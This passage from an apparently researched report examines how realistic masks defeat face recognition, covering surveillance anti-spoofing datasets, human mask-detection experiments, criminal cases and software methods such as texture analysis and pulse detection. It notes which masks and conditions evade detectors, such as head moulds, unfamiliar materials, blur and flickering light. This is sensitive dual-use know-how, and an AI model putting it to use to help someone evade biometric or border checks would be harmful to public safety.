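The study should also count people whose faces the detector never found. For impersonation, it needs to measure how often ordinary strangers match the target on the same footage, because a threshold chosen on sharp portraits may accept a different share of them on blurred footage.

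### Detecting masks in surveillance footage

In *Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced SuHiFiMask, which they describe as the first collection of presentation attacks filmed in real surveillance settings. It has 10,195 videos of 101 people in 40 places, including cafes, cinemas, car parks and security lanes. Seven models of surveillance camera recorded them by day and night, and in sunny, windy, cloudy and snowy weather. The participants ate, chatted and walked in front of one another, so many faces are small, blurred, turned away or partly hidden.

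The collection includes 232 masks: 93 plaster, 93 resin, 23 silicone, 10 pieces of headgear and 13 head moulds. It also has 200 flat attacks, such as posters and screens, and two adversarial patterns, one on a hat and one on a face mask.

The team tested four detectors, including its own, called CQIL. When the test showed people who weren't in the training videos, CQIL missed 11.1% of attacks and flagged 10.3% of genuine faces. The team then left one type of mask out of training and tested the detectors on that type alone:

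| Mask type left out of training | Masks missed by CQIL | Masks missed, all four detectors | Genuine faces flagged by CQIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 8.9% | 8.5–14.7% | 10.3% |
| Resin | 11.6% | 11.6–22.7% | 10.5% |
| Silicone | 13.6% | 13.6–26.6% | 10.9% |
| Headgear and head moulds | 41.2% | 35.5–43.3% | 11.8% |

Fang and colleagues point out that headgear and head moulds closely resemble a human head, so the detectors could no longer rely on the outline of a mask. That outline may be one of the few clues still visible at low resolution, and a covering that encloses the whole head removes it.

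These rates cover only faces that the software had already found, because the team discarded every frame without a detected face.

The clearest evidence that blur alone can make a mask harder to detect comes from a smaller collection of masks filmed at close range. Researchers blurred the same pictures by two amounts and changed nothing else. The average of CQIL's two error rates rose from 21.8% on the original pictures to 26.2% after slight blurring and 30.9% after stronger blurring. For another detector, CDCN, it rose from 37.6% to 51.2%, which is no better than guessing.

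Detectors trained on older close-range collections did almost as badly on SuHiFiMask, with average errors of 40% to 46%. Fang and colleagues attribute these errors to low resolution, motion blur and obstructed faces. But the older collections contained only printed photographs and replayed videos, so the detectors had also not been trained on masks.

### The 2023 challenge

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge*, describe a competition based on SuHiFiMask. The organisers used software to score the quality of each face image from 0 to 1. Teams trained their detectors on images scoring 0.3 or more, and the organisers tested the detectors on 161,882 images with lower scores. Of the 180 teams that entered, nine received a final ranking.

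The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, missed 5.07% of attacks (APCER) and flagged 4.38% of genuine faces as attacks (BPCER). The runner-up, from China Telecom, missed more attacks (9.20%) but flagged fewer genuine faces (1.91%). The ninth team missed 15.47% of attacks and flagged 8.53% of genuine faces. On the same kind of test, CQIL had missed 19.1% of attacks and flagged 12.8% of genuine faces.

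Several teams tried to prepare their networks for poor images. Baidu's team started with a sample of the training pictures and gradually added those that were hardest for the network. The fourth-placed team shrank pictures to between 20% and 75% of their original size and enlarged them again, to imitate cameras at different distances. The organisers found that large networks did better.

The same people and types of mask appeared in training and testing, so the winning result is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar masks. The attack rates also combine masks with posters, screens and patterns, so a weakness against one of them could go unnoticed.

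Even a 4% false alarm rate is high for a crowd. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and five of them are wearing masks. If the winner's rates applied to each person, it would probably detect all five or miss one, but it would also flag nearly 440 bare-faced people. The runner-up would flag about 190. A real system could reduce these errors by combining many frames of each person, but guards would still have to check many people without masks for each mask they found.

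A later method didn't improve on the winner. *Distributional Estimation of Data Uncertainty for Surveillance Face Anti-spoofing* (Huang, 2023) describes a network that estimates how uncertain each image is, so that training can weight clean and noisy images differently. The network missed 8.73% of attacks and flagged 8.67% of genuine faces as attacks.

### Mask detection from 1 to 100 metres

In November 2026, Igene and colleagues reported much better results at measured distances. They filmed 250 volunteers at 1, 10, 50, 75 and 100 metres with a phone and with a camera with a long telephoto lens. The software had to sort the recordings into bare faces, faces with ordinary coverings such as hats, scarves and glasses, and attacks. The attacks included printed photographs and cloth, rigid and silicone masks.

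The table shows how often the best and worst of four networks chose the right category:

| Camera and distance | Calculated face width | EfficientNet | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 10 m | 145 pixels | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Phone, 50 m | 29 pixels | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| Phone, 75 m (indoors) | 19 pixels | 93.9% | 64.9% |
| Phone, 100 m (outdoors) | 14 pixels | 93.2% | 71.3% |
| Telephoto camera, 100 m (outdoors) | 281 pixels | 98.1% | 94.2% |

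The telephoto camera did about as well at 100 metres as the phone did at 10, so distance matters mainly because it makes the face smaller and less sharp in the image. The face widths are approximate, since Igene and colleagues calculated them from the lens and sensor instead of measuring them in the videos.

Most errors involved genuine people. At long range, the networks often classified a bare face as one with an ordinary covering. Even MobileNetV3 detected at least 82.5% of attacks at every distance. No network classified an attack as a bare face unless the attacker also wore something like a hat or glasses.

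Faces captured by the phone at 75 and 100 metres were about as small as those in the 20-metre CCTV scene, so a face of 15 pixels can still contain enough detail to reveal a mask. But the conditions were much easier than in SuHiFiMask. The volunteers moved their heads only slightly, and the networks had trained on data from both cameras at all five distances. The test also covered only 26 people. A detector installed on an unfamiliar camera above a busy entrance would probably do worse.

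### How well recognisers identify bare faces in poor footage

Current recognisers still often fail on small faces, even without masks. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) tested its family of networks, designed for phones, on TinyFace, a collection of blurred and noisy low-resolution faces. The smallest network ranked the right person first for 46.1% of the faces and among the top 50 for 61.7%. The largest reached 49.5% and 65.0%. More powerful recognisers may do better, but with these networks, an investigator who checked 50 candidates would miss the right person for more than a third of the faces.

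Surveillance images are so hard to match that researchers also test on them with much looser thresholds. *FunFace* (2026) reports results on IJB-C, a moderately difficult collection, at thresholds that accept between one stranger in 10,000 and one in a million. For SurvFace, which contains 463,507 images of 15,573 people from real surveillance cameras, it uses thresholds that accept between 1% and 30% of strangers. Even at 1%, each search of a 10,000-person gallery would produce about 100 false matches, so a high recognition rate at that threshold would be little use for an automatic watchlist.

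A camera with more pixels can still produce poor images of faces. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) presents 8,090 poor-quality images of 102 people, all taken indoors with an 8-megapixel dome camera. Turned heads, uneven lighting, partly hidden faces and sensor noise made the people hard to recognise.

The system proposed with that dataset first enlarges each face using super-resolution software, which estimates missing detail based on the faces it was trained on. On a masked person, it might fill in ordinary skin and remove a sign of the mask. In SuHiFiMask, however, super-resolution trained together with the detector reduced CQIL's average error from 11.8% to 10.7%.

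### What a mask leaves exposed

A mask doesn't change the wearer's height, build, clothes or way of walking. Under the IEC standard, someone's gait can be described at 250 pixels per metre, half the density Meissner recommends for face recognition. A high-definition camera can therefore cover a scene nearly 8 metres wide and still record how a masked person walks.

The largest effort to use these clues is BRIAR, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), it aims to identify people from more than 300 metres away, through turbulent air, and from towers and drones. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes BRIAR footage taken from up to 1,000 metres away, with faces only 10 to 32 pixels wide. Igene and colleagues mention FarSight, a system that combines face, gait and body shape for this kind of footage.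 If a mask spoils the face comparison, such a system can still compare gait and body shape. *GaitFace* (2026) is a dataset that combines gait and face for long-range identification.

Clothes can link sightings within a day but are less useful a week later. The BRIAR collection therefore includes people in different outfits, along with obstructed views and motion blur, as *AttriBE* (2026) notes. Carried objects can also hide part of the body, and a heavy coat can hide the body's shape.

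Gait and body recognition need earlier footage of the same person for comparison. Police usually have photographs of suspects but seldom have recordings of them walking, so gait is often more useful for linking two sightings than for identifying a stranger. One link may still be enough to identify a masked person. If a coat and bag connect them to footage from ten minutes earlier, before they put the mask on, investigators can run a face search on the earlier footage.

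A vehicle can lead to a name more directly, even if the driver's face is covered. Under the standard, an operator should be able to recognise a vehicle's brand at 250 pixels per metre. Meissner gives 500 pixels per metre for reconstructing a number plate and 1,500 for reading it clearly, provided there isn't too much motion blur.

### Laws against face coverings

Some governments restrict face coverings, which avoids the need for software to see through them. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police order people to remove coverings worn mainly to hide their identity, in places where a senior officer has authorised this for a limited time. Nassau County, New York, banned masks worn to conceal identity in public in 2024, with exceptions for health and religion. Police who support such powers argue that masks let offenders disappear into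 a crowd and make it harder to prosecute them afterwards. Civil liberties groups argue that peaceful protesters may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as fear of an employer or a foreign government, and that bans discourage them from attending. They also worry that officers will challenge people who wear masks for medical or religious reasons. Face recognition makes masks matter more to both sides, because police can now search for an uncovered face long after a protest ends. *Masking protest* (Sampson, 2026), by a former UK Biometrics Commissioner, treats masks, face recognition and AI surveillance as connected questions of identity and accountability. A ban works only if officers notice the covering, which is easy with a scarf but may be hard with a realistic silicone mask.

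## Do people notice a realistic mask?

People seldom notice a realistic silicone mask unless someone tells them to look for one. In a mock passport check, only 13% of people who viewed a mask wearer from 2 metres mentioned a mask when asked for a reason to detain him. After reading about mask fraud, 90% said he was wearing one.

Whether people notice a mask matters for automatic systems because they often review the difficult cases from border gates, bank identity checks and police face searches. A reviewer who mistakes a mask for a real face may approve an impostor or send police after someone who merely resembles the mask.

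### Noticing a mask without being told

Sanders and colleagues published the first experiments on whether people notice realistic masks in 2017, using students in York and Kyoto. In one experiment, 120 people each looked at 20 photographs, one of which showed a silicone mask, and rated every face for qualities such as trustworthiness. Nobody mentioned a mask, even when asked whether anything about the faces was unusual.

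The team then had a man sit on a bench in a university courtyard and asked passers-by, 5 or 20 metres away, to rate him in the same way. Of the 160 people who saw a realistic mask, two mentioned it when asked what they thought of him. Three more mentioned it when asked about anything unusual. All five had stood 5 metres away.

Someone who doesn't mention a mask may still have noticed it. When the man wore an obvious party mask, fewer than half of the passers-by mentioned it in answer to the first question, and about a quarter still hadn't after the second. Perhaps they thought it was too obvious to point out, or that pointing it out would be rude. But that can't explain why only 3% mentioned the realistic masks.

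### A mock passport check at 2 metres

In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020), 54 visitors to an evening event at London's Science Museum acted as passport officers while a man in a silicone mask sat 2 metres away.

Half of the visitors received a passport with a photograph of the man in his mask, and 82% of them accepted it. The others received one with a photograph of a real person who resembled the mask, and 8% of them (about two people) accepted it. The 8% may understate the danger, since a fraudster could order a mask modelled on the photograph in a stolen passport.

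The visitors then answered three increasingly leading questions, with the man still in view. When asked for any other reason to refuse him entry, 13% mentioned a mask. Of the rest, 11% picked disguise from a list of possible concerns, bringing the total to 12 of the 54. The paper also reports that 36% ticked the disguise box, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. By either count, more visitors doubted the purpose of his trip (66%) or wanted his luggage searched for drugs (55%).

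Finally, the visitors read that the man spent half the evening as a fraudster in a realistic mask. Even then, 10% judged that he wasn't wearing one. Some of the other 90% may have said yes only because the question prompted them to. The experiment didn't include a test with the man's bare face to show how many people would say yes regardless.

The table compares the 2017 and 2020 experiments. In the photograph tests, people who had learned about the mask looked through all 20 pictures again and picked out any that seemed to show a mask.

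| Experiment | Viewers of a realistic mask | Mentioned a mask before being told | Identified it after being told | Real faces called masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, York | 60 | 0% | 70% | 13% |
| Photographs, Kyoto | 60 | 0% | 45–47% | 12% |
| Man on a bench, 5 or 20 m | 160 | 3% | 43% | 9% |
| Passport check, 2 m | 54 | 13% | 90% | Not tested |

The passers-by had turned away from the bench before they answered, so they relied on memory. That and the greater distance probably explain part of the gap between 43% and 90%.

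The museum visitors weren't trained officers, but Robertson and colleagues doubt that professionals would do much better, because earlier studies found no clear benefit from training or experience in matching faces. However, matching two faces and spotting an artificial one may be separate skills. In the passport check, the 12 people who noticed the disguise scored 83% on a standard face-matching test, and the 42 who didn't scored 81%.

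### Looking for a mask on purpose

People may be reluctant to call a stranger's face artificial while he is sitting in front of them. To avoid this, Sanders, Ueda and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs on a screen, one of a real face and one of a mask, and asked which was the mask (*More human than human*, 2019). Half of the participants were in York and half in Kyoto.

The first 120 people saw each pair for half a second and chose wrongly for 33% of the realistic masks, where guessing would have given 50%. Another 120 had unlimited time and chose wrongly for 20%. Both groups were right about party masks at least 97% of the time. Every realistic mask fooled somebody in the half-second test, so the mistakes weren't due to just a few very convincing masks.

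This task was much easier than a border officer's. The participants knew that every pair contained a mask, and they could compare it with the real face beside it. An officer usually judges one face at a time and may never have seen such a mask.

People took longer to judge faces of another race, by about 0.2 seconds in the first test and 0.45 in the second. The paper also reports that in the untimed test, people were 5 percentage points less accurate on realistic masks of another race. But its overall averages for that test show higher accuracy for faces of another race (91.0%) than for faces of people's own race (88.6%). The delay is therefore better supported than the loss of accuracy.

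In the courtyard experiment, passers-by who were asked to guess were more likely to think that a man of another race was wearing a mask, whether he was or not. At 5 metres, they said this of 22.5% of bare-faced men of another race, compared with 2.5% of bare-faced men of their own race. An officer with the same bias would catch more masks, but would also stop more innocent travellers of other races.

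### Individual ability and the region under the eyes

Some people are far better at spotting realistic masks than others. Sanders and Jenkins (2018), in *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection*, asked 30 people to sort single photographs into masks and real faces. Participants identified 40% of the realistic masks on average, but individual scores ranged from 5% to 100%.

That set also contained party masks. When Sanders and Jenkins replaced them with more realistic ones and tested 30 new people, the average rose to 74%, with a range of 43% to 91%. The party masks had probably led the first group to accept anything less obvious as a face. A guard who expects a crude rubber mask could make the same mistake.

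To find out what the best viewers were using, Sanders and Jenkins averaged the photographs of masks and those of real faces, then subtracted one average from the other. The two differed most around the eyes. They then repeated the calculation for the six best and six worst viewers, grouping the photographs by whether the viewers had called them masks or faces. In a strip just below the eyes, the correlation with the true difference was 0.95 for the best viewers and 0.59 for the worst.

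A mask may hide the lower eyelashes there, or leave a visible change of colour where the silicone meets the wearer's skin. The analysis doesn't prove that the best viewers were looking at this strip, because it compared only 12 people and didn't track their eyes. Museum visitors in the passport check gave many different reasons for suspecting a mask, though people often can't tell which cues they used.

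### Brain responses to masks

If people miss a mask, their brains might still respond to it differently than to a real face. For *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 people in 2017 and 2018, and 25 of them gave usable recordings. Each picture appeared for a quarter of a second, and participants pressed a button to say whether it showed a mask or a real face.

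A computer program trained on part of each person's recordings could tell from the rest whether that person had seen a realistic mask or a face. Its accuracy peaked at 76% between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and peaked again at about 600 milliseconds. For Halloween masks, accuracy reached 97%.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues think the early signal most likely reflects simple differences between the pictures, such as contrast. The later one may reflect people's unease at something almost human (the uncanny valley effect). But each participant used the same button for "mask" throughout, so the later signal could also come partly from making the decision or preparing to press the button. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the brain detects masks that the person overlooks.

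### What selection and training might achieve

An organisation could choose reviewers who are naturally good at recognising faces. *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of hyper-realistic face masks* (Robertson, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested 157 super-recognisers, people with exceptional scores on face recognition tests. It compared them with 238 volunteers who were keen on such tests but had ordinary scores, and with 173 undergraduates.

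All participants played border officers and looked at photographs of 36 travellers, 12 of whom wore masks. At first, they only had to say whether anything seemed suspicious. They then read about mask fraud, saw examples and judged the same photographs again.

| Group | Masks judged suspicious before the briefing | Masks identified after it | Real faces called masks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 72% | 89% | 5% |
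| Keen volunteers | 61% | 83% | 11% |
| Undergraduates | 47% | 80% | 13% |

The first column overstates how many people noticed a mask. Only about 16% of the explanations for these correct suspicions mentioned a mask, while other people wrote that the traveller looked angry or untrustworthy. About half of the participants also knew beforehand that such masks existed.

The undergraduates' score rose by 33 percentage points after the briefing, more than the 25-point gap between them and the super-recognisers. Some of the rise may be due to seeing the photographs twice, and the question had also changed. Still, telling staff about the masks and showing them examples is cheap and can be done for people of any ability.

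As with mask-detecting software, false alarms would limit the benefit. Even the super-recognisers' 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 500 unnecessary checks for every 10,000 travellers. Staff who did that many might soon stop taking their suspicions seriously.

Training people to look under the eyes is still only a proposal. The nearest evidence comes from *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, in which Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) taught people to look for flaws in computer-generated portraits. Super-recognisers again did better than other people. But as Live Science notes in *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, participants took the test straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Silicone masks also have different flaws from generated images.

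Unlike the participants in these experiments, a border officer can talk to the traveller. Sanders and Jenkins expect speech and movement to reveal more masks, especially if the voice or walk doesn't suit the apparent age of the face.

### Border and robbery cases

*Realistic Masks in the Real World* (Sanders and Jenkins, 2021) lists 41 criminal cases involving realistic masks between 2009 and 2019. According to the super-recogniser paper's summary, witnesses noticed 56% of the masks during the crime. They noticed masks far more often than unprompted participants did in the experiments, perhaps because people look hard at a robber. The list can't include masks that nobody discovered, so the true rate may be lower.

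In the best-known border case, a young Asian man wearing a silicone mask of an elderly white man took an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver on 29 October 2010. The Canadian news channel CP24 reports that border officials believed he had used only a loyalty card and a boarding pass obtained from a 55-year-old American. Airline staff noticed his young-looking hands but didn't ask for photo identification at the gate, according to CityNews' *Young man boards Air Canada flight wearing disguise* (2010). He took off the mask in a washroom during the flight, and Canadian officers detained him on arrival.

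This case is weak evidence that a mask can pass passport control, though psychologists often cite it as proof. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hong Kong airport staff arrested over masked passenger* reports that investigators suspected the passenger had travelled to Hong Kong on genuine Chinese documents, then swapped them for fakes and put on the mask before boarding. Passport officers may never have seen the mask. He also seems to have had help from inside the airport. In October 2011, a court jailed a former ground staff member for three years over this and another case, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Former airport ground staff member jailed for conspiracy to obtain services*. The mask deceived people at the gate or on the plane, and there is no sign that face recognition software was involved.

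In Ohio the same year, a white man robbed four banks, a credit union and a pharmacy of about $15,000, the South Florida Times reports. He wore a mask of a Black man, and police arrested a real Black man for one of the robberies. Six of seven bank tellers had picked him from a set of photographs, according to Sanders and colleagues' 2017 paper, and he was released only after the robber's girlfriend came forward. CBS News' *Police Fooled by Lifelike Mask in Ohio Robberies* confirms the mistaken arrest and reports that the robber pleaded guilty to six robberies. It adds that the innocent man's mother saw a picture of the robber on television and thought it was her son.

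The mask deceived the tellers, the police and someone who knew the suspect's face extremely well. Even a witness who realises that a robber is masked may describe the wrong sort of person. Sanders found in *Face perception and hyper realistic masks* that viewers attributed a mask's traits to its wearer even when they knew the face wasn't real.

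## How does software detect a mask in ordinary camera images?

Software can detect signs of a mask that people overlook, such as slightly wrong skin texture or the lack of a pulse. The better detectors have average error rates of about 1% to 5% on the kinds of mask in their training data, but some of them do no better than chance on unfamiliar kinds. A November 2025 test used printed nylon masks, which were not in the training data of any of the five detectors tested. Equal error rates ranged from 1.95% to 17.41% when people wore the masks on their faces, and from 4.43% to 28.40% when they wore them on the backs of their heads.

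Depth, infrared and thermal cameras can provide further clues, but most face recognition systems use ordinary colour cameras because they are cheap. Many tests of detectors for these cameras report an average error, the mean of APCER and BPCER, which would be 50% for guessing.

### Skin texture and colour

Real skin has pores, fine hairs and small variations in colour, while paint and resin often look smoother, shinier or more uniform. Early detectors measured these differences with fixed formulas. One of the most common, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes a 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and a 0 for each darker one. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its neighbours have 104, 98, 101, 97, 103, 99, 96 and 102, the code is 10101001. The software counts how often each code occurs across the face, and a classifier learns which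 counts are typical of skin and which of masks. Repeating this for each colour channel also captures differences in colour.

This works on fairly crude masks. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares published results for several methods. Local binary patterns had an average error of 1.9% on the resin masks in 3DMAD, the 2013 collection. The error rose to 24.0% on HKBU-MARs, which includes more realistic masks, and to 48.3% on HiFiMask, a much larger collection from 2021. Even the 3DMAD error may be too low, because the collection's makers filmed the masks and the real faces in separate sessions, so a detector could have learned differences in the recordings as well as in the skin.

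Silicone has a more realistic texture than resin. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (Raha and Chae, 2025) cites a texture detector developed specifically for silicone masks. The detector made no errors on 3DMAD but averaged 13.1% error on SMAD, a collection of 130 online videos, half of which show people in silicone masks.

Wax figures were even harder to detect. Jia, Hu and colleagues, in *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019), tested seven detectors that had done well on flat attacks or masks. Their equal error rates on wax figures ranged from 18.8% to 48.7%. All seven did worse when the figure and the real celebrity appeared in the same photograph than when the pictures came from different places, so some of their success on separate photographs probably came from differences in camera and lighting.

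Texture is also a poor clue when blur, compression or distance has removed fine detail. Heavy makeup can make a genuine user's skin look artificial, so the software may mistake their face for a mask.

### Learned features and HiFiMask

Developers can train a neural network to detect masks without a formula for texture. They give it thousands of labelled pictures of faces and masks, and training adjusts the network until it can separate the two groups. It may learn to use skin texture, reflections, the edges of eye openings or any other difference between the groups.

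Some networks have layers that favour fine detail. An ordinary layer multiplies the pixels in a small window by a set of weights and adds up the results. A central difference layer first subtracts the value of the middle pixel, x₀, from every pixel in the window:

output = Σ wₙ (xₙ − x₀)

The layer outputs zero for an evenly coloured patch, whether dark or bright, so it responds to small changes across the surface and not to overall brightness. Chen, Yao and colleagues combined this type of layer with ordinary ones in *A Dual-stream Framework for 3D Mask Face Presentation Attack Detection* and came second in a 2021 competition.

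The competition used HiFiMask, a dataset that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Contrastive Context-Aware Learning for 3D High-Fidelity Mask Face Presentation Attack Detection* to make such tests harder. Its 54,600 videos show 75 people, 25 from each of three skin-tone groups, and three masks of each person, one each of plaster, resin and a transparent material. The team filmed with seven devices in six scenes, under six kinds of lighting.

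ResNet50, a standard network, had an average error of 4.7% when its training data included all three mask materials. When the team left out one material at a time and tested the network on it, the average error rose to 18.5%. The error for transparent masks was 34.0%.

Liu and colleagues also developed a training method that uses pairs of pictures. One pair might show a person's bare face and a resin mask of that person, so the network can't rely on identity and has to learn the difference in material. The method halved the error on familiar materials, to 2.4%, but reduced the error on unfamiliar ones only to 16.7%.

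The competition's test also included a mask material missing from the training data. The winning team, VisionLabs, missed 3.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of genuine faces, while Chen, Yao and colleagues missed 1.9% and wrongly flagged 4.5%.

Heat maps show which parts of the picture influenced the second-placed network. It relied on strong reflections from the nose for transparent masks, and on the eyes, which are difficult to imitate, for plaster and resin masks. But it also used a small coloured hook near the ear, visible on most masks in the collection. Masks outside the collection might not have that hook, which would leave the network with one less clue.

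The winning method, which analyses several parts of the face separately, also did worse outside HiFiMask. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it had an average error of 2.2% on HiFiMask. After the same training, its error was 7.7% on HKBU-MARs and 21.3% on 3DMAD, although 3DMAD's masks are less realistic. How well software detects a mask can therefore depend on which collection it was trained on.

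### Facial movement

A rigid mask moves in one piece, while a real mouth and cheeks also move separately from the rest of the head. Software can measure this with optical flow, which estimates how far each small patch of the picture shifts between frames. If a person's head moves five pixels to the right, most patches on a rigid mask shift by about five pixels, but a patch on the lower lip of a talking face might also move three pixels down. The software subtracts the shared movement and examines what remains.

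This clue is weak if the person keeps still or the clip is very short. It should also be less reliable for silicone and latex masks, which show some of the wearer's expressions. FASTEN, a detector that combines appearance and motion, had an average error of 2.1% on HiFiMask, but that collection has no silicone masks.

### Requests to blink or turn

A challenge-response check prompts the user to do something, such as blink, smile or turn their head. A printed photograph can't respond, and a recorded video probably won't match an unpredictable request.

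However, someone in a mask can also follow the instructions by turning their head or, if the mask has eye openings, blinking. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note that even a flat photograph with holes for the eyes and mouth can defeat checks for blinking and mouth movement. A correct response suggests that a living person is present, which is also true when that person is wearing a mask.

Asking the user to move can still help another check detect a mask. Turning the head may bring the mask's edge into view, and a broad smile may reveal stiff cheeks. But each request takes time, and some genuine users can't comply, for example because of facial paralysis.

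### Looking for a pulse

With each heartbeat, slightly more blood flows through the skin of the face. Blood absorbs green light strongly, so the skin's green value falls very slightly in the camera image. A mask covers the skin and has no pulse of its own. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) is the technique of measuring these colour changes with a camera. A basic version has five steps:

1. The software follows the face through the video and selects several areas of skin, such as the forehead and both cheeks.
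2. In every frame, it averages the green values of all the pixels in each area. A 10-second clip at 30 frames per second gives 300 averages per area. Averaging is necessary because random noise in a single pixel can hide the pulse. Over 10,000 pixels, independent noise shrinks by a factor of 100.
3. It filters out changes that are too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat. A range of 0.7 to 4 hertz (cycles per second) covers heart rates from 42 to 240 beats a minute.
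4. It calculates how strongly the averages vary at each remaining frequency and finds the highest peak.
5. It compares the peaks from the different areas. All parts of a real face share one heart, so their peaks should be at the same frequency.

A heart rate of 72 beats a minute is 72/60, or 1.2 hertz. The length of the clip limits how precisely the software can measure this. A clip of T seconds separates frequencies about 1/T hertz apart, so a 10-second clip resolves 0.1 hertz, or 6 beats a minute. It can tell 72 beats from 78 but not reliably from 74. These invented results show what the software might find:

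| Strongest frequency (hertz) | Forehead | Left cheek | Right cheek | Wall behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Mask, steady light | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Mask, flickering light | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The 10-second clip has 34 possible peaks between 0.7 and 4 hertz. If noise made each of them equally likely in each area, all three areas would agree by chance about once in 1,156 attempts. But a flickering light affects every area at once and can give a mask a false pulse. Liu and colleagues deliberately used lights that varied at 0.7 to 4 hertz in three of HiFiMask's six scenes. Software can recognise this flicker because the wall has the same peak as the face. *TransRPPG* (2021) describes a mask detector that analyses the background together with the face.

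Movement can also interfere with the pulse signal. If a person nods twice a second, light and shadow on the face change at 2 hertz, which is within the range of a heartbeat. In *A Robust Remote Photoplethysmography Method*, Protopopov (2025) lists movement, lighting and makeup among the factors that distort the signal, and adds that researchers had tested recent methods on people who hardly moved, in constant light.

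Video compression saves space partly by discarding colour changes too small for viewers to notice, which can include those caused by the pulse. In poor light, the image contains more noise relative to the signal. Some methods address these problems. For example, *Deep Pulse-Signal Magnification for remote Heart Rate Estimation in Compressed Videos* (2024) deals with compression, and *Weighted Combination and Singular Spectrum Analysis Based Remote Photoplethysmography Pulse Extraction* (2025) deals with low light. However, these methods measure heart rate, and measuring it more accurately doesn't necessarily improve mask detection.

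A longer clip lets the software measure heart rate more precisely, but it also gives the person more time to move. A two-second clip is almost useless because it can only separate heart rates that are at least about 30 beats per minute apart. The choice of skin areas also matters, because someone with a false nose still has a visible pulse in their cheeks. The software would have to check the nose separately.

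### Masks unlike those in training

An attacker can choose a mask that the detector's developers never saw. To imitate this, researchers train a detector on one collection and test it on another. Jiang and colleagues list results for detectors trained on 3DMAD, then tested either on other people from 3DMAD or on HKBU-MARs:

| Detector | What it uses | Average error on 3DMAD | Average error on HKBU-MARs |
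|---|---|---|---|
| Local binary patterns | Texture | 1.9% | 47.7% |
| CDCN++ | Learned fine detail | 4.2% | 50.3% |
| HRFP, the 2021 competition winner | Learned features from parts of the face | 2.3% | 25.8% |
| FASTEN | Appearance and motion | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| CFrPPG | Pulse | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| LeTSrPPG | Pulse | 11.8% | 15.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Appearance and text | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The texture detectors were excellent on familiar masks but useless on unfamiliar ones. LeTSrPPG was much worse than the texture detectors on familiar masks, but it lost only about 4 percentage points on the new collection because it looks for a pulse, which no mask has, whatever its material or colour. CFrPPG also looks for a pulse but had weaker results, so the method of extracting the pulse matters too.

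The two collections differ in cameras, lighting and participants as well as masks, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed. They are also small, with masks of 17 people in 3DMAD and 12 in HKBU-MARs.

**Domain generalisation** is meant to make a detector ignore differences between collections. Developers train it on several collections at once to favour features that work in all of them. In one version, they train a second network to predict which collection a picture came from, and penalise the detector for features that make the prediction easy. In another, they repeatedly hold back one collection during training and adjust the detector so that what it learns from the others also works on the held-back one. Neither method guarantees that the detector will recognise a mask that differs from all the training examples in a new way.

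**One-class detection** learns what genuine faces look like and flags anything too different, so it doesn't rely on examples of every attack. It could catch a new kind of mask, but it could also flag a genuine user who wears unusual makeup or uses an unfamiliar camera. A mask that closely resembles a real face would still pass.

Liu and colleagues report a comparison in which each detector faced one type of attack missing from its training data. Both detectors in this table used colour and depth images:

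| Attack left out of training | Ordinary detector (MC-PixBiS) | One-class detector (MCCNN-OCCL-GMM) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper masks | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Rigid masks | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Flexible masks | 49.7% | 22.8% |
| Glasses | 16.0% | 50.0% |
| Average of all seven types | 10.5% | 22.7% |

The one-class detector more than halved the average error on flexible masks, where the ordinary detector failed completely. It did worse than the ordinary detector on the other three types shown and on average. A system could use both, but it would raise more false alarms.

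### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from a huge number of pictures and their captions. It turns pictures and text into comparable embeddings, so that the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". To detect masks, the software compares a face image with descriptions of a real face and of a mask, then chooses the closer description. The model may have learned enough about materials and faces from this broad training to recognise masks that a specialised collection leaves out.

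Jiang and colleagues used an existing model, CLIP, without changing its internal values. They added related terms, such as mask materials and pores, to the text descriptions and trained the system to select the terms relevant to each picture. They also trained it to ignore parts of the picture, such as the background, that don't help distinguish a mask from a face.

The descriptions greatly reduced errors. With HiFiMask for training and 3DMAD for testing, CLIP had an average error of 18.1% with a simple fixed phrase, 12.4% when training adjusted the wording, and 1.0% with the full method. FLIP, which retrains CLIP itself, had an error of 4.8%. In four tests on unfamiliar collections, the full method used a single frame from each video and had an average error between 0.4% and 2.3%.

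These are the best results in the comparison, but none of the three collections is described as containing silicone masks. The error from 3DMAD to HKBU-MARs also varied widely across the 20 repetitions, averaging 2.3% with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points.

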